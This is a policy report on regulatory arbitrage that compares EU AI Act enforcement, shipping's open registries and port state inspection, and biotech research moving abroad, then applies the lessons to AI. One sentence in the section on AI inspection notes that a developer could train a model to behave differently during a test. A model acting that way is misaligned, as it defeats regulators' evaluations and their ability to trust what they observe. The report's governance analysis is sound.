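Under the EU's AI Act, only the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce the duties on providers of general-purpose models. The Act does not use the one-stop shop for these models, so a developer can't get a different supervisor by moving its European headquarters from Paris to Dublin. Central enforcement also makes sense because few developers make such models and few officials can evaluate them, while the same model may be in use in all 27 member states.

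Central enforcement should also avoid Ireland's problem with collecting fines, because a challenge in the EU's courts does not automatically suspend a Commission decision. In competition cases, firms usually have to pay the fine provisionally or provide a bank guarantee while they appeal.

Having the European Commission alone enforce the rules creates a different risk, because a company that wants weak enforcement has to persuade only one institution, and no board of other regulators can overrule it. Lancieri and colleagues think that the French developer Mistral has already partly succeeded in shifting EU regulation in its favour. The Commission also negotiates on trade, so a foreign government can put pressure on it more easily than on 27 independent authorities.

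Central enforcement doesn't solve the problem of Clearview either. The AI Act bans AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. But the Act applies to foreign providers if they sell their systems in the EU or the output is used there, whereas the GDPR can apply to a company because it monitors people in Europe. If Clearview has no European customers and nobody uses its results in Europe, the ban probably doesn't apply to it, even though its database contains many Europeans' faces.

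For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the Act relies mainly on national authorities. Unlike the GDPR, it lets each authority act against a system sold in its country, wherever the provider has its headquarters, so a provider with a friendly regulator in one member state can still face action from the others. If one authority restricts a system and nobody objects within three months, the others must take appropriate measures too.

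National sandboxes give firms more choice. As *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* explains, member states set them up partly to attract AI businesses, so they have a reason to make the sandboxes pleasant to use.

A firm's potential gain is limited, because a national authority can't relax the Act's requirements in the sandbox, and completing the tests doesn't create a legal presumption that a system complies. But participants who follow the authority's guidance in good faith are protected from fines under the Act. They also receive a report on what they did, which other authorities must take into account when they assess the system. A provider whose system may not comply would therefore do best to seek an authority that gives generous guidance.

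Suppose that an authority in one EU country tells a provider that its hiring system needs only light human supervision, when an authority in another would have required much more. The first country attracts the provider, but the lighter supervision may affect job applicants in all 27 EU countries. The second authority can still restrict the system in its own market, but it would have to contradict the first authority's advice, and the provider could say that it had relied on that advice.

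The paper calls for common rules and guidance from the Commission and the AI Board, on which every member state has a representative. The Irish cases suggest that guidance may not be enough. Other countries had influence over Ireland because they could see its draft decisions, object to them and get a binding ruling. A similar right to see and challenge a sandbox's important interpretations would make it harder for firms to benefit from choosing a lenient sandbox. It would also make sandboxes slower and less confidential, and since participation is voluntary, some firms would stop using them.

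## Shipping: permissive registries and inspection in port

Clearview could ignore European fines because it had nothing in Europe to lose. Shipowners are rarely in that position, because ships earn money by calling at ports, where governments can detain them. Owners have registered ships in lenient countries for about a century. Governments first tried to control the registries and mostly failed. They then began inspecting ships on arrival, which worked better.

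### What a flag brings

A ship has the nationality of the country whose flag it flies. On the high seas, normally only that country, called the flag state, has authority over the ship. The flag state certifies that the ship is safe, sets the rules on crew and working conditions, and investigates accidents.

A shipowner chooses a flag much as a founder chooses where to incorporate. A Greek family might form a Liberian company to own a single tanker, register the tanker in Liberia and never send it there. The family would deal with the private company in Virginia that runs the registry for Liberia. Before choosing, it would compare taxes, fees, rules on hiring foreign crew and how ships under each flag are treated in port.

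A flag of convenience is the flag of a country with which the ship's owner has little or no real connection. The more neutral term is "open registry", meaning a registry that accepts foreign-owned ships and has few nationality requirements. Panama, Liberia and Honduras attracted many owners after the Second World War with low taxes and light rules, according to *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025). Trade unions feared for safety and working conditions.

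The world fleet had a capacity of 2.5 billion deadweight tons (the weight that ships can carry) on 1 January 2026, according to *Maritime and other transport* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Ships registered in Liberia accounted for 447 million tons, Panama 350 million and the Marshall Islands 318 million, together roughly 44% of the total. Most of the owners are based elsewhere. Greek companies own more capacity than those of any other country, and UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) found that 88% of it was under foreign flags.

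Registries compete for ships because owners pay fees for each one and can move it to another flag within days. These fees can be a substantial source of income for a small country.

### Why control at the source failed

Governments first tried to limit which ships a country could register. In 1956 the UN's International Law Commission proposed requiring a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea still requires one, but no treaty in force defines it. One proposal would have required people or companies based in the flag state to own most of the ship. National practice varied so much that the Commission left the term undefined. Its draft made the link a condition for other states to recognise a ship's nationality, but diplomats removed that condition in 1958.

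A court case removed most of the rule's remaining force. The *Saiga* was a tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. It flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, but its owner was in Cyprus and its manager in Scotland. Guinea seized it in 1997, and Saint Vincent sued. Guinea argued that it did not have to recognise the ship's nationality, because Saint Vincent had no authority over the owner or operator and so could not control the ship.

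The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected this argument in *The M/V "SAIGA" (No. 2) Case* (1999). It held that the genuine link requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties, not to let other states challenge a registration. A state that suspects a flag state of poor control may report the facts to it. This remedy is weak because it leaves the investigation to the government that may have neglected its duties.

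Cavalcanti de Mello Filho defends the ruling. More than 70% of the world's tonnage is in open registries, so the opposite result could have caused chaos. An owner's address is also a poor guide to how well a flag state supervises its ships. A small country can supervise a large fleet with a few offices in shipping centres, reputable classification societies (private bodies that inspect ships) and the power to strike bad ships off its register.

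A UN convention of 1986 would have defined the link more closely. It required each flag state to have its nationals take part in either owning or crewing its ships, and let the state choose which. To enter into force, the convention needs 40 parties with at least a quarter of the world's tonnage. It had 15 parties in March 2023, according to UNCTAD. Liberia had joined, but Panama and the Marshall Islands had not. If only one registry had accepted the requirements, it would have lost ships to the others, as in the registry game described earlier.

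The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, approved its first guidelines on ship registration only in April 2026. Infomarine's *IMO approves new guidelines on ship registration* notes that there is still no binding international framework.

### Inspection in port

A ship in a foreign port is inside another country's territory, and that country can set conditions for entering and leaving. Under port state control, the country inspects foreign ships that enter its ports and detains them if necessary. European governments became much more interested in port state control after March 1978, when the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil.

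The Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) was signed in 1982. It now has 27 active maritime authorities, from Canada and most of coastal Europe, according to the Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*. Russia's membership has been suspended since 2022.

**Selection.** The authorities choose ships by risk. A presentation from the insurer UK P&I Club sets out the points that make a ship high-risk:

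| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Oil, gas or chemical tanker, bulk carrier or passenger ship | 2 |
| More than 12 years old | 1 |
| Flag with a poor record | 1 or 2 |
| Classification society with a poor record | 1 |
| Operating company with a poor record | 2 |
| Two or more detentions in the past 36 months | 1 |

Five points are enough to make a ship high-risk. A 15-year-old oil tanker with no other problems has five points under the flag of Tanzania, which has one of the worst records, but only three under Liberia's. The Paris MoU's *Selection scheme* makes a high-risk ship due for inspection five to six months after the last one, and a standard-risk ship after 10 to 12 months. Low-risk ships are due after 24 to 36 months, but only ships with a well-performing flag can qualify as low-risk. BIMCO (2018), a shipping association, explains that a collision or a complaint from the crew can also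 trigger an inspection.

**Inspection.** Officers board the ship, check its certificates and look at its condition. They inspect it in more detail if they find clear grounds for concern. In 2025 they carried out 16,474 inspections and found faults in 60% of them, most often in fire safety, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025*.

**Detention.** If a fault makes the ship too dangerous to sail, the officers detain it until the owner fixes the fault. They did this 688 times in 2025, or in 4.18% of inspections, up from 4.03% in 2024. Detention is an effective penalty because the ship is already in port and its owner loses money every day it stays there. The officers don't have to collect a fine from a company overseas.

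**Publication.** Each year the Paris MoU puts flags on a White, Grey or Black List, based on their detentions over three years. It treats 7% as the allowable detention rate. If N is the number of inspections and p is 0.07, the two limits are

upper limit = Np + 0.5 + 1.645√(Np(1 − p))

lower limit = Np − 0.5 − 1.645√(Np(1 − p))

A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the Black List, and one with fewer than the lower limit goes on the White List. The square-root term keeps a few unlucky inspections from putting a small registry on the Black List.

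Panama had 5,731 inspections from 2023 to 2025. A 7% detention rate would have meant about 401 detentions, and the formula sets a lower limit of 369 and an upper limit of 433. Panama is on the White List because it had 338 detentions, fewer than the lower limit. Cameroon had 44 detentions in 138 inspections, above its upper limit of 15.

The authorities can ban a ship from every port in the region if they detain it repeatedly, if it sails while under detention, or if it fails to go to the repair yard it was sent to. They issued 19 bans in 2025. A first ban lasts for months, and a ship that is banned repeatedly can lose access permanently.

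### How port inspection changes what registries offer

The lists give owners a reason to prefer a stricter registry. Suppose an inspection has a 10% chance of ending in a week's detention, and the ship earns $40,000 a day. Each inspection then costs the owner $28,000 on average. If a bad flag means two inspections a year instead of one, the extra inspection costs more than a $20,000 saving on fees and taxes would cover.

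Large open registries have responded by competing on compliance, predictable prices and their place on the White List, according to *Big Three* (2026), an article in the trade magazine The Maritime Executive. Their detention rates are far below those of the worst registries, and the Marshall Islands' rate was slightly lower than Greece's in 2025.

| Flag | Inspections in 2025 | Detentions | Rate | Paris MoU list |
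|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 364 | 6 | 1.6% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 1,657 | 55 | 3.3% | White |
| Greece | 168 | 6 | 3.6% | White |
| Liberia | 2,221 | 105 | 4.7% | White |
| Panama | 1,891 | 103 | 5.4% | White |
| Comoros | 89 | 21 | 23.6% | Black |
| Tanzania | 85 | 24 | 28.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 35 | 12 | 34.3% | Black |

The White List is not a very demanding test, since it includes Liberia and Panama, whose detention rates are above the 4.18% average. But other measures also favour the large open registries. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, scores flags on 19 criteria, including detentions and treaty ratification. None of the five largest open registries had more than one negative score, according to Container News' *ICS releases 2025–2026 Flag State Performance Table*.

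Panama responded to this pressure by setting age limits for ships joining its register, the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List reported. It had slipped to the Grey List, and its maritime authority had found that bulk carriers, general cargo ships and tankers over 15 years old accounted for more than 70% of its detentions. Panama is now back on the White List, though the age limits may not be the reason. Its detention rate was slightly higher in 2025 than in 2024, so it probably returned because a worse year dropped out of the three-year calculation.

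### The "no more favourable treatment" clause

A treaty normally binds only the states that join it. A country could therefore attract shipowners to its registry by staying out of a treaty that is expensive to comply with, and its ships would have an advantage over those of countries that had joined.

Several shipping treaties prevent this with a "no more favourable treatment" clause. When a ship from a state that has not joined the treaty enters the port of a state that has, inspectors must not treat it better than a ship from a member state. Ship Inspection's *What is the "no more favourable treatment" rule* gives the example of the air pollution limits in Annex VI to MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. Many flag states have not joined the annex, but their ships must still meet its requirements to pass inspection in the ports of states that have.

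A ship whose flag state has not joined the treaty is harder to inspect because it has no certificate under the treaty. According to the IMO procedures in RISK4SEA's *Ships of Non-Parties*, the inspector should still make sure that it provides an equivalent level of safety and environmental protection. The treaty's clause on these ships works without the flag state's agreement because it binds the port state, which has authority over its own ports.

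In *What is the "no more favourable treatment" clause*, a help page of the Bahamas registry, Lo Piccolo says the clause is meant to protect ratifying countries' ships from a competitive disadvantage. The Bahamas is a large open registry, so once it has joined a treaty, it has a commercial interest in inspectors applying that treaty to its rivals' ships. The clause does not affect ships that trade only between countries outside the treaty.

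### Whether inspection makes ships safer

A low detention rate may mean that ships are safe or that inspectors are missing faults, so it doesn't show whether the system works. The Tokyo MoU, the equivalent agreement for the Asia-Pacific region, offers slightly better evidence. World Ports' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* says the MoU claims that a falling accident rate, and its strong correlation with the detention rate, prove that inspections are effective. But ships have also become safer for other reasons, such as better navigation equipment, and the correlation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from inspections.

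Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff used Swedish records from 1996 to 2001 to follow ships from one inspection to the next in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (2008). They estimated that an inspection reduced the number of faults found at the next one by 63%. Some of this fall might have happened without the inspection, because inspectors target ships that look bad at the time, and an unusually bad result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The study measured faults rather than accidents.

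In *Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections* (2011), Sabine Knapp, Govert Bijwaard and Christiaan Heij used data on more than half a million ship arrivals between 2002 and 2007, including inspections by the American and Australian authorities. They estimated how much an inspection improved a ship's chances of survival, using a statistical model of how long ships last before a total loss. They put the average benefit of a port state inspection at about $70,000 to $190,000. The median was only $20,000 to $45,000, so a small number of risky ships accounted for much of the benefit, which supports choosing ships for inspection by risk.

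The inspections were not random, so these estimates could be wrong in either direction. If inspectors notice dangers that are missing from the data, the ships they inspect are worse than they seem, and the study understates the benefit. If owners keep their worst ships away from strict ports, the study may overstate the benefit. But an inspection costs far less than $70,000, so a much smaller benefit than estimated would still justify the cost.

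### Ships that stay away from ports

Port inspection doesn't work on a ship that has no reason to come back. Since the end of 2018, EU rules have required owners to scrap EU-flagged ships at approved yards. The EU's list long excluded the South Asian yards that break up ships on tidal beaches, though these yards usually pay more for the ships. India, Bangladesh and Türkiye did 80% of the world's ship recycling in 2025, according to UNCTAD.

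An owner can avoid the EU rule by selling the ship to a dealer, who registers it in a country such as Comoros or Palau for its last voyage. This is often lawful because the rule depends on the ship's flag. In the formula from the start of this report, the lost revenue R is zero, because a ship headed for scrap has no future business in Europe.

A 2016 study for the European Commission proposed a way to restore the incentive. Owners of ships calling at EU ports would pay into a fund, whatever the ship's flag, and the last owner would get the money back if an approved yard scrapped the ship. The owner would then still have money at stake after the ship's last visit. The EU has not adopted the scheme.

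Tankers that carry oil in breach of sanctions, which Western governments call the shadow fleet, are a bigger problem. Many are old, and it is often unclear who owns or insures them. Some claim a flag that no government has given them, and a few claim the flag of a country that has no international registry. The IMO has identified 587 ships with false flags, up from 529 in April, and nearly 40 states have reported misuse of their flags (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*).

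OFAC's *Iranian Shadow Fleet Reliance on False Flags for Sanctions Evasion* (2026), an alert from the US Treasury's sanctions office, explains that even shadow-fleet ships need a registration to get services. It describes a network that once lawfully registered ships for Dominica, Guyana, Eswatini and Nicaragua. The four countries ended the arrangement, partly because the network had given flags to shadow-fleet ships, but in several cases the network kept issuing their flags. An insurer that relied on a certificate without checking with the government could easily have been fooled.

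Port inspectors rarely see these ships. The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships may pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port, and so fall outside its system. Governments have therefore started to board them at sea. A warship may board a ship on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship has no nationality. The Insider's *EU forces board Russian "shadow fleet" tanker* (2026) reported that on 13 November 2026 EU forces boarded the tanker *Midag* in the Mediterranean, confirmed that its flag was false, and then let it continue its voyage. Proving that a ship has no flag is easier than deciding who will hold it, under which law and at whose expense.

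Some owners have responded by choosing a real flag. According to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026), 50 shadow tankers delivered Russian oil under the Russian flag in September 2026, up from 22 a year earlier, while the number of shadow vessels with false flags had fallen from 120 to 48. The IMO's much higher figure covers ships of every type and trade. After about 40 countries met in Paris on 4 December, a group of them promised to board more ships. But a real Russian flag gives a tanker far more legal protection than a false one, and the Russian navy has begun to escort some of these tankers, according to EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers*.

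Cavalcanti de Mello Filho would go further against "flags of deceit", meaning states that knowingly shelter the shadow fleet. Under this proposal, other states could refuse to recognise such a flag when they need to protect their own rights, even if the registration is valid. This would restore some of the power that the *Saiga* ruling took from them. But a government could abuse that power by accusing a flag state of bad faith whenever it wanted to stop a rival's ship.

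### What an AI service has to enter

A ship must enter a port to deliver its cargo. An AI service has no single equivalent of a port, but it usually depends on other businesses to reach its users and get paid. Each of these businesses could serve as a port for some AI services but not for others.

| Possible "port" | Who needs it | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment systems and banks | Services that charge for access, and AI-run companies with ordinary customers | Free services, and those paid in cryptocurrency |
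| App stores | Services that want many phone users | Websites, and apps that people have already installed |
| Cloud providers and data centres | Anyone who runs a large model for many users | Users who run a smaller model on their own computer |

Payment systems are probably the closest match to a port. An AI-run company registered in the Marshall Islands that sells to Germans needs a way to receive their money, just as a ship needs somewhere to unload. A few card networks and banks handle most such payments, so a government would not have to find every company itself. App stores are a weaker match because, as with DeepSeek in Italy, removing an app mainly stops new downloads.

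A country can inspect data centres much as it inspects ships in port, but only those on its own territory. France can inspect a data centre near Paris, but a company can serve French users from servers in Brazil. Training sites are harder to move than rented servers, but a country without any has none to inspect, however many users it has.

These businesses also differ from ports because most are private companies based in a few countries. A port authority can detain a ship directly, but a government that wants to block an AI service must usually order Apple or a bank to do it. The order should work if the company does a lot of business in that country, though a small country has less influence over Apple than over its own harbour.

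AI models are also harder to inspect than ships. Shipping inspectors apply detailed treaties and can check directly whether, for example, a fire door closes. There is less agreement about what makes an AI model safe, and a developer could train a model to behave differently during a test. Detaining a model is also less effective than detaining a ship, because a second copy can keep running elsewhere while a regulator examines the first.

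Port inspectors can detain only ships that enter port, and some AI developers, such as Clearview, can affect people in a country without having a presence there. Regulators also can't recall a model's weights by acting against the developer once someone has downloaded them.

Port control was also easier to develop because the countries with the ports were mostly richer and more powerful than the countries with the worst registries. Cameroon can do little to retaliate if France detains ships flying its flag. Russian-flagged tankers are harder to stop, partly because Russia can retaliate. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so most countries that tried to exclude their models would confront a much stronger government. The comparison with shipping therefore works better for AI-run companies than for the models they use, because the companies' charters may come from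 small countries that need access to foreign banks.

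## Biotechnology: research that moves abroad

A laboratory can do the restricted part of its work in another country and bring home only the result, whereas governments can inspect ships in port. In this respect, biotechnology is more like AI development than shipping is. American stem-cell scientists have had a reason to consider working abroad since 2001, and their experience has contributed to the common claim that strict rules drive research away.

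Whether research moves abroad depends on the kind of rule. Under a funding limit, the government won't pay for some research, but the research stays legal. A ban makes the research illegal. A clinical rule controls what doctors may try on patients, but not laboratory work. A scientist who loses a grant can look for private money at home, while a doctor who can't get permission to treat patients has to wait or go elsewhere. Clinical rules should therefore push more work abroad than funding limits do.

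### The American limit on stem-cell funding

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson's laboratory in Wisconsin first isolated human ones in 1998, using corporate money because Congress had barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced a compromise under which the government would pay for research on existing cell lines (stocks of cells that renew themselves) but not on new ones. According to Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, the policy lasted until March 2009. It did not restrict private or state money, though a laboratory that also took federal money had to keep the federally funded work physically separate from the rest.

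*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated how the policy affected American research by comparing stem cells with RNA interference (RNAi), a way of switching off genes. The comparison was needed because other countries were catching up with the United States in many sciences anyway, so a falling American share of stem cell research would be weak evidence of the policy's effect. Scientists had pioneered both fields in the United States in 1998 and thought them similarly important, but no policy restricted RNAi. The methods also differ so much that laboratories could not easily switch from one to the other.

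The study took 16 seminal papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNAi, and counted how often later papers from the United States and from other countries cited them each year. Put simply, it compared two ratios:

relative US output = (US growth ÷ foreign growth in citations to stem-cell papers) ÷ (US growth ÷ foreign growth in citations to RNAi papers)

Suppose American citations to the stem-cell papers double while foreign ones quadruple, a ratio of 0.5. If American citations to the RNAi papers triple while foreign ones quadruple, that ratio is 0.75. American stem-cell research is then at two-thirds (0.5 ÷ 0.75) of its expected level.

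| Period | Shortfall in US follow-on research |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% |
| 2002–2003 | 59% |
| 2004–2007 | 29% |
| 2007 alone | None measurable |

Over the whole period the shortfall was 35–40%. The August policy can't explain much of the drop in 2001, because a paper takes six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues attribute the drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put stem-cell grant applications on hold. The prospect of a restriction apparently reduced research before any restriction was in place.

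The result was similar when they replaced RNAi with neighbouring articles from the same journals. It was weaker when they used other stem-cell research, on adult or animal cells, where only 2002 and 2003 stood out. They distrust that comparison because scientists could switch into such work. But switching by Americans should have made the gap look larger, so it doesn't explain the smaller gap.

Scientists at the top 25 American universities led the recovery. Their output averaged about 33% below the expected level, compared with 46% below at other American institutions, and had almost completely recovered after 2003. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards, while papers by Americans alone fell much more. Some scientists had found a mild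 form of arbitrage, in which a partner abroad could do the work that federal money would not cover, without anyone having to move.

*Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell* counted all publications and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The American share of embryonic stem-cell papers rose from 22% in 1998–2001 to 31% in 2006–2008, while its share of RNAi papers fell from 47% to 34%. The results differ partly because Furman and colleagues followed only research that cites a few early papers, so they would miss an entirely new line of work. The full count can't show a brief dip, and it groups 2001 with the previous three years, when the field was so new that a few papers could change the share.

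The policy probably caused a real but temporary loss. Neither study found that the United States had fallen permanently behind, and *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* found no decline in the relative output of American researchers over time.

### Whether the scientists moved

A country can lose research without losing any researchers, so citation counts can't settle whether people left. Levine (2006), in *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists*, surveyed them. As California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes the results, American stem-cell scientists were significantly more likely than other biomedical scientists to have received a job offer in the previous year. The extra offers came especially from overseas, according to BioEdge's *ARE STEM CELL SCIENTISTS MIGRATING?*

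Changes in law seem to have had only a small effect on where scientists actually moved. The best-known emigrant, Roger Pedersen, left San Francisco for Cambridge in 2001, but he had decided to go before Bush announced the policy. Levine later found in *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* that permissive rules helped predict which countries scientists wanted to work in. However, China's appeal to Americans was largely limited to members of the Chinese diaspora. Family and language kept people at home even when another country's rules suited them better.

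Many scientists could also find better rules without leaving the United States. In November 2004, Californians voted to spend $3 billion on stem-cell research over ten years. *State stem cell policy and the geographic preferences of scientists* found that permissive state policies strongly predicted where scientists preferred to work. New Jersey, the first state to pay out research grants, did so only in December 2005, and lawsuits delayed most of California's money until 2007. So state money can't have started the recovery in 2004, though it probably helped sustain it.

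Some states banned the research outright. Louisiana prohibited any use or destruction of embryos and recognised them as "juridical persons". That status did not apply in Massachusetts, where a researcher could do the same work legally. Furman and colleagues observe that states with such bans were generally not well placed to do the research anyway, so the bans drove little of it out.

### Treatments carried out abroad

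Clinical rules have sent a little work abroad. In April 2016 a boy was born after mitochondrial replacement, a technique that combines the nuclear DNA of one woman's egg with another woman's healthy mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. His mother carried a mutation that causes Leigh syndrome, a fatal disease, and had already lost two children to it. A team led by John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, made the embryo there and transferred it to the mother's womb in Mexico, because American regulators could not authorise the transfer.

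Zhang said Mexico had "no rules". Two legal scholars later argued that the procedure broke Mexico's federal regulations on health research, so weak enforcement may have been what drew him there. In August 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told Zhang to stop marketing the technique, but the child had already been born and Zhang faced no known penalty. The boy's parents declined further tests of his mitochondria unless they were medically necessary, so other doctors could learn little from the case. Britain, by contrast, legalised the technique in 2015 and licensed it patient by patient. Doctors there had reported eight births by July 2025 and are following the children's health.

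Fattorini (2025) reports in *In a Honduran city, biotechs create gene therapy cocktails to fight aging* that the organisers of Próspera, a charter city on the Honduran island of Roatán, advertise a "flexible" regulatory jurisdiction. Minicircle, a Texan company, set up a clinical site there in 2021 to study a gene therapy meant to slow ageing. Another company, Unlimited Bio, incorporated in the city in 2024, and its chief executive says that the lax rules help it pursue its goals. But Minicircle's trial also has a site in Austin, so the company has not simply left to escape American regulation. A permissive jurisdiction can also be insecure. Honduras's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the law behind zones like Próspera was unconstitutional.

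### What embryo-editing companies said and did

Several American startups announced in 2025 that they wanted to edit the genes of human embryos. Because a child would pass the changes on to later generations, most countries with rules on the subject forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The US Congress has blocked it for about a decade by adding a clause to spending bills that stops the FDA from considering trials. Privately funded laboratory work is legal in most states, as the law professor Hank Greely explained in KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*. A company could therefore do years of research in California and go abroad only for the last step, as Zhang did.

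Alexander and Swetlitz's *'Superbabies' startup seeks funds for controversial gene editing push* (2025) reports that Bootstrap Bio, a Californian startup, was raising money for embryo editing in June 2025. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that one of the company's founders suggested it might test gene editing on adults in Próspera. The company shut down later in 2025.

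Preventive, in San Francisco, has richer backers, including Sam Altman of OpenAI. *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* (Glazer, Long and Marcus, 2025) reported that it was working towards the birth of a genetically engineered baby. Long said in KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* that the company was exploring other jurisdictions, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, denied that it had found a couple to take part and said there would be no baby until research showed the technique was safe.

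Manhattan Genomics chose a different course. Its co-founder Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) that the company wanted to work "in the light, with transparency". The company had closed by March 2026 after a conflict between its founders. Tie started Origin Genomics, which promised to operate "exclusively in the United States" and to offer mitochondrial replacement only if American law changed. According to the campaign group Center for Genetics and Society, Tie has also pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to experimental treatments, as a way around the federal limits. Using these laws would be arbitrage within the United States, but a state law can't by itself lift a federal restriction.

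Piquard (2026) reported in *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* that Preventive and Origin Genomics were still pursuing embryo editing in May. Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Origin was testing its technology on cells in New York in September. Neither company has announced a pregnancy.

So far, relocation has been discussed more often than it has happened. The two companies that closed cited money and internal conflict, though a legal treatment would presumably have been easier to fund. Science is also an obstacle. An edit may reach only some of an embryo's cells, and doctors can safely test just a few cells before a pregnancy begins. A permissive government can let a company go ahead despite that problem, but can't remove it. At a 2025 meeting, the biologist Max Berry said that a well-funded group could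 probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Three scientific societies estimated that the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade.

Private contracts can restrain a company too. The Broad Institute, which licenses some of the most precise editing tools, told Undark that its written licences prohibit using them to modify the human germline (the cells that pass DNA to descendants). A company that depends on such a licence could lose it by breaking that term, whether in Dubai or in Boston.

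### He Jiankui

The first gene-edited babies, twin girls, were born in China in 2018. He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, had edited their genes when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was born later.

The Chinese project had American connections. He Jiankui had trained at Rice and Stanford universities, and several American scientists knew of the plans beforehand but did not publicly raise the alarm. Michael Deem, who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate at Rice, told the Associated Press that he was in China when participants gave their consent. Deem's lawyers later denied that he had done any research on human subjects in the project.

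In December 2019 a Chinese court found He Jiankui guilty of illegal medical practice, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. China then made implanting a gene-edited embryo a specific crime, effective March 2021. A government can enforce or rewrite vague rules after a scandal, so China's vague rules did not make it a reliable haven.

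China could punish He Jiankui easily because the work and the scientist were both in China. A Californian who edited embryos in a country that allowed it would be harder to prosecute at home. A legislature could criminalize embryo editing by its citizens abroad, as Italy did with surrogacy in 2024, but the American budget clause only restricts what the FDA may consider.

### The 14-day rule

Embryo research is also the best example of a limit that held without a treaty. For decades scientists did not grow human embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days after fertilisation. An American advisory board proposed the limit in 1979, and Britain's Warnock committee did so in 1984. At around 14 days the primitive streak appears, a line that marks the start of the body's layout, and the embryo can usually no longer split into twins.

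Britain made the 14-day limit law in 1990, and about a dozen countries eventually had similar laws. Elsewhere, including in the United States, scientists followed professional guidelines. Funders and universities enforced these, and leading journals expected authors to comply. A scientist who moved to a country without a law would still have needed a grant and somewhere to publish. It also helped that the limit was a set number of days, which left little room to argue about whether an experiment had exceeded it.

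But for most of that time the rule did not restrict scientists in practice, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for more than about nine days. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York reached 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Many scientists then argued for a longer limit, since studying the third and fourth weeks of development could help explain miscarriages and birth defects. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing embryos past the limit from its list of prohibited research. It said regulators could consider such experiments case by case where the law allowed them and the public broadly supported them. National laws did not change, although Britain's regulator proposed in 2024 to extend the limit to 28 days.

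Critics can fairly say that the profession relaxed its rule as soon as the rule began to restrict research. But the leading laboratories did stop as the rule required, and the debate over changing it took five years. Scientists have also learned to build embryo-like structures from stem cells. These structures often fall outside the legal definition of an embryo. As with the EU's AI Act, it can be easier to change how something is classified than to move the work to another country.

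### How far the comparison holds for AI

In 2001 only a handful of laboratories could isolate human embryonic stem cells and keep them alive. An American who wanted to work abroad usually needed one of these laboratories as a partner, which limited how quickly the research could move. Few teams can train a leading AI model either. But much of what their skill achieves is stored in the model's weights, so a firm abroad can adapt a downloaded model without hiring the people who trained it. Tacit skill should therefore slow the relocation of frontier training much more than the relocation of services built on existing models.

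Equipment needs also make biotechnology easier to move abroad than large-scale AI training. Most countries have fertility clinics, and Harrington has estimated that embryo editing could cost as little as a few thousand dollars per attempt. A company that had finished its research would need little more than a willing clinic. Próspera could host a gene-therapy trial or register the company that owns an AI model, but it could not easily supply the chips and power for a large training run.

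The 14-day rule depended heavily on academics' need to publish. AI companies make money from products and can keep their methods secret, so a journal's refusal would do them little harm. Even in medicine, journals can act only on violations they know about. *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry* (Qiu, 2026) describes a girl in Shanghai who died within days of receiving an experimental gene-editing treatment in March 2025. A year later her doctors published their preclinical findings in *Nature* without mentioning her death.

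A regulator at home has more power if the company needs its approval to sell the result. The FDA accepts foreign trials only if they met proper clinical standards and it can check the data. Undisclosed deaths like the one in Shanghai have led to warnings against using Chinese data in American drug development. A company that moves its trial to escape those standards may be unable to sell the drug at home. (Germany applies a similar condition to research materials, admitting only stem-cell lines made before May 2007.) A couple who go abroad for embryo editing need no such approval to come home with the resulting pregnancy.

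AI can resemble either case. A developer that trains a model abroad and wants to sell it at home needs access to that market, as the drug maker does. If it publishes the weights instead, people at home may copy the model before any regulator hears of it.

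## Whether rules protecting AI systems themselves could survive relocation

A government that distrusts foreign drug trials is protecting the patients at home who will take the drug. If a government wanted to protect AI systems from mistreatment, the possible victims would be the systems themselves, which may run on servers in another country.
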